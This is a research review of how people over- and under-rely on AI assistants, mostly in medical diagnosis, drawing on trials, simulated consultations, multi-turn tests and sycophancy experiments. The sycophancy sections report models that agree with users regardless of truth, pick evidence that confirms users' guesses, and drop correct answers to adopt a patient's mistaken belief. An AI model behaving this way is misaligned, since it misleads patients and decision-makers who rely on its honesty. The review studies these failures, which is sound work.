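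People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, compared with 65.3 per cent for those without it, even though half of the advice was wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong advice. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, because the odds of being right were 22 per cent higher for every ten points of confidence. But a user who relies on feeling unsure to know when to check an answer may not feel unsure when the assistant is wrong.

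#### Time limits

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The limit reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent of the time) as without it (74.6 per cent). This is somewhat at odds with a commentary, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026), which reports that reviews find automation bias more common under time pressure.

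Shaw and Nave's combined analysis of the three experiments may explain the difference. Under time pressure, people who consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one only 6.2 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than usual. Most of this drop came from people who rejected the wrong answer but failed to find the right one. The experiment also counted unfinished answers as wrong, which probably contributed. In this task, time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to find the right answer more than their willingness to reject a wrong one.

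Hurried people also had good reason to use the assistant. When it was right, those who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of problems under the time limit, far more than unaided people solved with unlimited time. When it was wrong, people who consulted it that often solved 12.1 per cent.

#### Rewards and feedback

For the third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20.0 per cent. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

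The result is encouraging, but rewards and feedback also improved unaided performance, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. People given wrong advice still scored about 19 points below their score without an assistant, compared with about 12 points in the group without rewards or feedback. Each participant solved only one problem without the assistant, so the change in this gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that it narrowed. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, which is important because a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

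In these experiments, participants followed more wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and fewer if they scored higher on a short reasoning test. Those with higher scores and time to think were still at substantial risk of following a wrong answer, and none of them had specialist knowledge that could have exposed the error.

### Errors that doctors share with the assistant

To estimate how often doctors would have made the assistant's mistake anyway, researchers need a record of its advice in cases where doctors couldn't see it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that kept such a record. In April and May 2025, thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which ran on GPT-4o. A separate assistant, built on GPT-4o and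 GPT-4o-mini, followed each conversation and suggested possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The researchers assigned the consultations at random, and doctors saw these suggestions in 140 of them. In the other 120, the assistant ran out of the doctors' sight and they had no outside help.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57 per cent). It was wrong in 47 consultations where doctors couldn't see it, and their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40 per cent). Without this second group, all 29 matches might have looked like over-reliance. The difference of about 17 points suggests that seeing wrong advice misled some doctors, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and the adjusted confidence interval ran from a slight reduction in matches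 to an increase of nearly 37 points.

Doctors benefited from the assistance overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the list included a correct one in 75 per cent of assisted consultations and 65 per cent of unassisted ones. The first diagnosis was correct in 56 per cent of assisted consultations, compared with 51 per cent of unassisted ones, but this difference was inconclusive.

The published counts also allow a rough estimate of gains and losses, assuming that a correct first diagnosis always matched the assistant's main suggestion when that suggestion was correct.

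| Correct first diagnosis | Doctor saw the suggestion | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Suggestion wrong | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

Right suggestions therefore seem to have raised doctors' accuracy by about 18 points, and wrong ones seem to have lowered it by about as much. Accuracy rose overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong. These raw counts do not adjust for differences between doctors and cases, and the bottom row contains few correct diagnoses.

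The assistant seemed to help greatly on the hardest quarter of cases (44 points) and to do slight harm on the easiest quarter (8 points). But the researchers defined an easy case as one that the unassisted doctors got right, so some cases probably counted as easy or hard because those doctors had been lucky or unlucky. This would exaggerate both effects. At least one of the researchers was also affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. The doctors in the comparison group could not use the reference books or websites they would normally have.

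### Why people miss what the assistant leaves out

Anyone who uses an alarm also has to interpret its silence. The hypothetical sepsis alarm described earlier stays silent for 892 of every 1,000 patients, one of whom has sepsis. Its silence lowers a patient's chance of having sepsis from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900, so the hospital can calculate the risk a nurse takes by attending to someone else first.

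How reassuring a system's silence should be depends on how often it stays silent when the problem is present and how often it does so when the problem is absent. For the alarm, these probabilities are 10 and 90 per cent. For a chat assistant that has said nothing about a drug interaction, nobody normally knows either number. The doctor may not have told it about the second drug, or may have asked only about the dose. The model may have had little training text about that interaction, or may have given a short answer that covered other risks. There may also be no interaction. Every case looks the same to the doctor, who sees only an answer that doesn't mention an interaction.

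A person can make an omission error after an incomplete answer without ever deciding to rely on the assistant. For example, a doctor might ask about a problem and receive a list of four possible causes. Once she has considered all four, the job feels finished, even if there are others. She cannot accept or reject a missing cause because the assistant did not mention it. Checking the four listed causes will not reveal it either, so a doctor who is careful about wrong advice can still make this error.

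Evidence on omissions comes mainly from systems that flag problems. In Skitka's study, students whose automated aid gave no prompt for an event were more likely to miss it than students who had no aid. Sánchez reports that people reading medical images were much less accurate when an AI missed a cancer, but warns that such evidence comes from small or non-randomised studies.

A much larger trial shows that a flagging system can miss some cases without making the overall result worse. MASAI, which had more than 105,000 participants in the Swedish breast screening programme, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two people. If radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. According to Sánchez, the rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 participants with AI support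 and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0. The trial tested the whole screening procedure, so individual radiologists may still have missed cancers that the AI failed to flag.

That trial was possible because the AI examined every mammogram for one disease, and the researchers could count the cancers that appeared later. These sources include no similar trial of chat assistants. Qazi and colleagues planted wrong recommendations, and Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers, so neither experiment shows how often people miss an omission from an otherwise correct reply. A direct test would give some doctors a complete answer and others the same answer without one important point, then compare how many in each group dealt with that point.

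The Madrid assistant might reduce omissions, because it suggested questions during the consultation unprompted. But a doctor who grows used to these suggestions may come to treat them as a complete checklist, and so overlook questions the assistant leaves out.

### Why people reject right advice

Anchoring can also lead people to reject correct advice. Suppose a doctor has already decided that a patient's upper abdominal pain comes from gallstones, and the assistant then suggests a heart attack. She has to weigh reasons she already finds convincing against reasons she has only just read. She may also check the suggestion for flaws more closely than if it had agreed with her. Because the assistant hasn't examined the patient, she can usually find something in its reply that doesn't fit, and one poor detail may be enough for her to dismiss a correct warning.

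Whether people see an assistant's advice before or after forming their own judgment affects which error is more likely. A doctor who reads the advice first may anchor on it, while one who makes a diagnosis first may anchor on her own view. Asking people to commit to a judgment before they see the advice could protect them from its errors but make them slower to accept its corrections.

Shaw and Nave cite research showing that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, a pattern called *algorithm aversion*. They also cite work in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. So under-reliance does not come from a general dislike of machines, and the same person may accept an assistant's advice about a dose but ignore its advice about a diagnosis.

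The best-known evidence for under-reliance on a language model is now mostly of historical interest, because it concerns GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine who had access to a language model with others who had only conventional resources. According to ConsultantLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*, physicians took part in November and December 2023 and had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those in the AI group could use the model alongside their usual resources. Sánchez reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

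Physicians with GPT-4 thus gained two points, although the model they could use had an 18-point advantage. Some may have seen the right answer and rejected it, which is under-reliance. Others may never have seen it, because they asked a narrow question, left out part of the case or didn't consult the model. The overall scores don't separate these explanations. A physician who lacks practice in questioning a model needs different help from one who distrusts a good answer.

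The same group's 2025 trial moved from diagnosis to patient management, where physicians decide what to do next. Cusacovich and colleagues summarise its result as a modest improvement in patient care tasks when physicians had GPT-4 support and received case information in stages. The two trials used different tasks, so the later result doesn't show that physicians had learned to use the model better.

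Experiments that record both the advice and the response show more clearly how often people reject right advice. In Madrid, doctors who saw a correct main suggestion still ranked a different diagnosis first in 16 of 89 consultations (18 per cent). Some may have listed the correct diagnosis second or third, which in practice could still lead to the right test. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people overrode only 7.3 per cent of the right answers they received. They had chosen to ask for help with a puzzle and probably had no strong opinion about the answer, whereas a doctor twenty minutes into a consultation often has one.

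### What planted errors can show

Researchers plant errors because a good assistant makes too few on its own for a small experiment. Planting errors also lets them assign right and wrong advice at random, so any difference in performance must come from the advice or from chance. Random assignment allowed Qazi and colleagues to establish that wrong recommendations lowered physicians' scores, which they could not have done by watching 44 physicians at work and waiting for the model to make a mistake.

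Like Joint Activity Testing, an experiment of this kind can't show how often an assistant will be wrong in practice. Half of the recommendations in Qazi's treatment group were wrong, as were about half of the answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Noticing several errors in quick succession may make participants suspicious, so the results may underestimate how readily people accept an occasional error from an assistant that is nearly always right. But participants may also accept advice more readily than they would at work, because researchers supplied it and they know that a mistake on a written case will harm nobody. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

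The type of error matters as much as the number. A planted error can fall on a case that the doctor would have found easy, where wrong advice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. An assistant's own errors may be more common on cases that doctors also find hard. The Madrid doctors matched 40 per cent of the assistant's wrong suggestions without seeing them, so the advice had fewer correct answers to change. Planted errors can therefore exaggerate the harm an assistant does. They can also understate it if the experimenter plants errors that any specialist would notice, since a model's real mistakes may be subtler.

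Some researchers use models' own mistakes instead. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest images in which readers saw advice from two models. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images and was right 27 per cent of the time. This gives more realistic errors, but the models' reasoning also differed, so accuracy alone may not explain any difference between the two conditions. The Madrid design avoids this problem because the same assistant produced the advice whether or not the doctor saw it.

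### Evidence from working clinics

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors in two Chinese hospitals were adopting an AI's conclusions in ordinary practice. Their paper, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot built on a small version of GPT-4. Patients talked to PreA for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist, and it then produced a report with their medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, and the researchers assigned about a third of the patients to see a specialist without using PreA.

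If specialists had adopted PreA's wording or conclusions wholesale, their notes on PreA patients should have looked different from their notes on other patients. Tao and colleagues tried to tell the two sets apart with a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, but it did little better than guessing (P = 0.81). They also found no significant difference when they compared history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately. They took these results as compelling evidence that specialists had not directly adopted the AI's content.

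However, the trial had specialists read the report on the patient's own phone so that they could not paste it into their notes, and they spent an average of 15 seconds on it. When the researchers compared reports with notes, they found that physicians had written nothing on about a quarter to a third of the items, depending on whether the items concerned history, diagnosis or tests. If a busy specialist followed a suggestion but recorded little, a classifier would find almost no trace of it.

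Other results suggest that the reports did affect the consultations. Consultations were 28.7 per cent shorter for patients who had used PreA on their own (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4). Of the 72 specialists who called PreA useful or very useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The notes agreed with PreA's diagnosis in 66.7 per cent of cases, but specialists could have accepted the suggestion or reached the same conclusion themselves.

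The trial is still evidence against assuming that doctors will copy whatever a chatbot gives them, since it involved real patients and many more doctors than the simulations. But Tao and colleagues did not compare how specialists responded to correct and wrong reports. A specialist who used every correct report and rejected every wrong one could have produced the same overall result as one who accepted some of both.

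## What is lost or distorted in the exchange of information

When researchers plant an error, they decide in advance what advice people will see, but in ordinary use the advice depends on the conversation. The person has to notice the facts that matter and type them in, the assistant has to interpret them correctly and give a useful answer, and the person has to pick out the right point from it. A failure at any of these steps can lead to a bad decision, even if the assistant would have answered correctly if given the whole case.

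### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared what models can do when given a full description of a case with what people achieve by talking to them. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two of ten scenarios about someone falling ill. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions, any one of which counted as a right answer.

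The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the assistant groups averaged about a third, the control group reached about 47 per cent. The control group was also more likely to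 name one of the dangerous conditions the doctors had listed as red flags.

The control group used their usual sources, so the trial shows that these assistants did worse than those sources, not that they did worse than no help. One possible reason is that a web page about gallstones lists the typical symptoms, including some the reader had not thought to mention, while an assistant's reply depends on the symptoms the user chose to type.

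### Where the information disappeared

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see roughly where the correct answers disappeared.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
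| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with about 95% of answers to the full scenario. It reached the person's final answer in under 35% of conversations. People therefore lost more correct answers after the assistant mentioned them than by never getting them. These figures are rough, because a longer list is more likely to include a right condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

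The trial's scenarios described the symptoms in writing, mixed with irrelevant details, so it hardly tested whether people notice their own symptoms. At home, a person with a sore leg may not notice that one calf is more swollen than the other, or may not think it matters.

Information can be lost as soon as people describe a problem to the assistant. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 of the first messages contained only part of the necessary information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in seven of these 16 conversations, but not in the other nine. One person given the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the assistant towards one explanation.

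The assistants sometimes misinterpreted the information they did receive. In two of the 30 conversations, the assistant expanded on a single term not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). Some answers were wrong for the person's circumstances. In one conversation, the assistant recommended calling part of a US phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

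In the most serious example, two people used GPT-4o for a scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed, so the opposite advice is less arbitrary than it looks. But a terrible headache with a stiff neck is reason enough to seek urgent care, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

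Finally, people had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The assistants mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were right. Of the conditions that people listed in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were right, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

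### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers commonly test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it succeeded. The writer of an exam question has already selected the facts to present, which many participants could not do themselves.

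The researchers also had GPT-4o take the participants' place as the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people. They did well at this on different scenarios from real people, and the two groups' results for choosing an action were only weakly related. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none. A language model may pass on most of a scenario in orderly sentences, which a worried person often doesn't do.

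Much of the research on longer conversations also uses simulated users, so it can show how a model responds to a certain kind of input but not how often real people provide it.

### How far the results apply

The participants were members of the public and faced no real danger. A frightened person in pain might describe the symptoms less well than someone reading them from a screen, or might take more care. Doctors know better which facts to report, so they would probably omit fewer when typing. But physicians who used GPT-4 in an earlier trial also scored far below GPT-4 alone. The scenarios covered common conditions, and people searching the web might struggle more with rare ones.

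All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people would benefit. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models available in July 2026, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The patients were scripts, so the test does not replicate the trial. In four cases that doctors had written, the patient opened with a vague message and revealed signs of danger later.

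In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any question. They were least careful when the patient's description sounded harmless. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and later disclosed having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, a combination that can be fatal. None of the three models asked in its first reply about long-term illness or regular medication. When a patient wrote only "chest hurt", all three began with warning signs and questions.

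When Hua and colleagues added an instruction to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave such advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Each model handled each case once per condition, so the counts show that the problem persists in newer models but can't establish how common it is. The missing questions matter because, in a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors reached the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases from the referral letter and the patient's history alone.

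The order of information in a reply also affects what the person takes away. When Hua and colleagues gave ChatGPT the vomiting message, it listed possible causes, bland foods and warning signs, then asked its questions at the end, which a tired patient might not reach.

### Problems that arrive over several messages

Even if a person eventually supplies every fact, the assistant may use them badly because they arrived separately. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on 600 tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. They split each task into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini played a user who revealed at most one per message.

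In one problem, the simulated user first asks only how long a boy called Jay will need to make his snowballs. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before the last message will probably say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12. To reach it, the assistant has to abandon its first calculation.

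In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored on average 39 per cent lower when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because the models kept about 95 per cent of their original score when a single message listed all the pieces. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task across just two messages was enough to lower scores.

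The models could often still solve the tasks, but much less consistently. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared the better runs with the worse ones. Scores in the better runs fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A user who has had one good conversation with an assistant therefore has little reason to expect the next to go as well, even on the same problem.

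Laban and Hayashi give several reasons why the models went wrong. The models tended to offer a complete answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too much on that answer when new facts arrived, and paid more attention to the first and last messages than to those in between. Long replies made this worse because they contained more assumptions. The models' early guesses also became part of the text from which they generated later replies. This pattern resembles premature closure in doctors, which means settling on a diagnosis too soon. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

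Later tests have found similar losses in newer models:

- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used series of questions that real patients had asked. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. GPT-4o started lower, at 58.2, and fell to 50.2. Follow-up questions may also be harder, so the conversation may not account for the whole drop.
- *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 with users who changed what they wanted partway through. Accuracy fell by up to about 30 per cent.
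- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting a model search documents improved its answers but did not remove the loss. Splitting a question into messages also changed which documents the search found.

A result from medicine seems to contradict these findings. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested six older models in simulated consultations. They were about as accurate after three rounds of conversation as when they answered a written exam question directly, with scores differing by at most six points. But the simulated patient began with a detailed account of the case, and the models gave their diagnosis only at the end, when they had the full record. They therefore had less to guess at the start and less reason to settle on a diagnosis early. The number of messages may matter less than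 whether the assistant answers before it has the important facts.

### Why agreement may not be evidence

People often ask an assistant about an idea they already have. If the assistant tends to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call *sycophancy*, its agreement can make them more confident in the idea without giving them any reason to be.

Suppose that an intelligence analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a factory makes weapon parts. She tells an adviser what she suspects, and the adviser agrees. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should now hold:

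odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if she is right ÷ chance of agreement if she is wrong)

Her odds before are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The table applies the rule to three advisers, with invented numbers.

| Adviser | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Her probability after agreement | Her probability after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent colleague | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |
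| Assistant that usually agrees | 95% | 80% | 44% | 14% |
| Assistant that agrees regardless | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |

The colleague's agreement is four times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, so it should raise her confidence considerably. The last assistant agrees equally often in both cases, so its agreement should leave her confidence at 40 per cent. If she asks it three times and mistakes each reply for a colleague's independent opinion, its agreement will raise her confidence to about 98 per cent. Repeating a question to an accurate assistant is a milder form of this problem, because its second answer is likely to repeat any mistake in its first.

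An assistant that usually agrees is more useful when it objects than when it agrees. In this example, its disagreement should lower her confidence as much as the colleague's would. A user who has learned to dismiss an assistant's praise should therefore not dismiss its objections too.

An assistant can mislead the analyst without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider an assistant that chooses evidence to fit the user's idea. If the analyst has mentioned weapons, such an assistant might tell her that the factory has guards, buys high-grade steel and works at night. These facts may all be true, but they might also fit a factory making aircraft parts. If she treats them as a fair sample, each one makes her more confident. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would become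 surer of the first idea in this way without getting closer to the truth.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people recruited online and a chat assistant running GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people think of something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. Over three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and the assistant showed them more examples.

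When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose the examples without special instructions, 5.9 per cent did, yet this group's confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Confidence fell by 56.8 points in the group with random examples, which was mostly appropriate because around 70 per cent of that group had still not found the rule. GPT-5.1 without special instructions had about the same effect as an assistant that the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses, with which 8.4 per cent found the rule.

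Flattery does not seem to explain the result. When the assistant was instructed to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8 per cent of them found the rule, slightly more than with the unmodified assistant. GPT-5.1 may have taken each guess as a request for examples that fit it, which would have the same effect on the user as flattery. The task was an abstract game of about five minutes, so the effect may not be the same size in a diagnosis or an intelligence assessment, where people have more knowledge of their own to test an idea against.

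In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices worked on a complex problem with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47.4 per cent of interactions with the endorsing chatbot and 3 per cent with the correcting one. Only the correcting chatbot significantly improved performance, yet participants rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 per cent did not notice the sycophancy. People's satisfaction with an assistant is therefore a poor guide to whether it corrects them.

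### Patients who have already decided what is wrong

A user's belief can also damage the assistant's reasoning. Zuo and colleagues tested this with 1,273 cases from the US medical licensing exam, each with four possible answers. GPT-4o-mini played a patient who was convinced of one of the wrong answers. The patient reported facts that contradicted this belief but played them down, and never gave the belief up. After three rounds of conversation, the assistant chose an answer.

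| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a convinced patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

When the models made errors, they tended to adopt the patient's belief. If they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random, a third of their errors would have matched it. In fact, 81.0 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors matched it, as did 46.7 per cent of the errors made by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model with the lowest share. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, while o1-mini, a model built to reason before answering, was hardly affected. This differs from Laban and Hayashi's result for reasoning models, but their tasks withheld facts. The patients in Zuo's study supplied the facts but slanted them, and more reasoning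 can correct a slant more easily than it can supply a missing fact.

The slant can remain in the transcript of the conversation. When GPT-3.5 Turbo interviewed the convinced patient and o1-mini made the diagnosis from the transcript, accuracy was 63.7 per cent. That was much higher than when GPT-3.5 Turbo did both tasks, but more than 20 points lower than when o1-mini did both. With GPT-4o as the interviewer, o1-mini reached only 72.8 per cent. A doctor who reads a chatbot's notes on such a patient may face a similar difficulty, because the notes contain only the answers to questions the chatbot asked.

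Zuo and colleagues describe their patient as a stress test that may overestimate the effect in ordinary consultations, where people are usually less insistent. The patient also used medical terms that few real patients would know, and all the models are old. Newer models may resist a determined patient as well as o1-mini did, but many people bring their views into a conversation less forcefully. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, in which the advice in borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms.

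### When conversation repairs an error

People can also correct mistakes in a conversation, which they cannot do with a printed risk score. In Bean's transcripts, some people added missing symptoms because the assistant asked for them. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

Another participant held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the assistant had suggested. This is a sound way to get around sycophancy, because a fact the assistant was not given cannot have shaped its suggestions. An analyst could do the same by asking what a factory might be making before mentioning weapons.

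Corrections can also make an answer worse. In two of the 30 transcripts, the assistant began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed. Yielding helps when the user is right but does harm when the user is wrong, and the people who most need help often cannot tell whether they are right.

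Even a justified correction may not fully work if the earlier mistake stays in the conversation. Laban and Hayashi had the simulated user restate every fact at the end, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent on four of their tasks. When GPT-4o received the same facts in a single message at the start of a new conversation, it scored 90.9 per cent. A doctor who realises halfway through that she left out something important may therefore do better to present the whole case in a new conversation than to add the missing fact to the old one.

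## How stated and implied confidence steers reliance

A doctor who cannot tell whether a chat assistant's answer is right can still look for signs of how reliable it is, and those signs are mostly in the wording. "The dose is 40 mg" sounds more certain than "I'm not sure, but the dose may be 40 mg", so she will probably check the tentative answer more carefully. That difference in checking only helps her if tentative answers are wrong more often than confident ones.

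### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the chance of being right. Suppose an assistant gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 50 with 60 per cent confidence. If 40 of the 90 per cent answers are right, their accuracy is 80 per cent and the assistant is overconfident by 10 points on those answers. If 30 of the 60 per cent answers are right, its confidence in them matches their accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example it is 5 points.

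An assistant's confidence can show a doctor which answers to check only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This property is called *discrimination*, and good calibration does not guarantee it. An assistant that states 70 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers measure discrimination by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

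### From the model's probability to the reader's impression

Three quantities can go by the name of confidence when someone reads an assistant's answer:

- *Model confidence* is the probability that the model assigns to the answer.
- *Expressed confidence* is how certain the wording is.
- *Inferred confidence* is the reader's own estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

Chat assistants don't normally display the model's confidence, so readers have to infer it from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which a model assigns option C a 46 per cent probability, but a person who reads its explanation is 95 per cent sure that C is right.

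They suggest two reasons, neither of them established, why a model's wording may sound more certain than its probabilities justify. Developers train models on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like long, detailed explanations, so training may favour answers that are too convincing. The model also writes its explanation after its answer. Once it has written "C", the most likely continuation is an argument for C, even if it gave C only a slightly higher probability than B.

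A model's apparent confidence depends on how researchers measure it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person described a piece and an AI had to find and place it. The AI assigned its chosen moves an average probability of 97 per cent, but only 53 per cent were right. When the researchers asked the model to state how likely each candidate piece was, the calibration error fell from 44 points to 15. But the AI conveyed little of this uncertainty to its human partner. The three models tested, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, asked for clarification on only 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of instructions.

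Readers take fluency, length and detail as signs of knowledge because in people they often are. A junior doctor who barely knows a drug will usually hesitate or speak vaguely, and would have to invent details to sound like an expert. But a language model can produce a fluent, detailed paragraph whether or not its training text contained the relevant fact.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

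Steyvers and colleagues measured the difference between model confidence and inferred confidence in experiments with 301 US adults recruited online. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on ten academic subjects, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. Some participants read the model's ordinary explanations, while others read versions of varying length that began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

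| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, ordinary explanation | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, wording matched to model confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (AUC)** | | | |
| Model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
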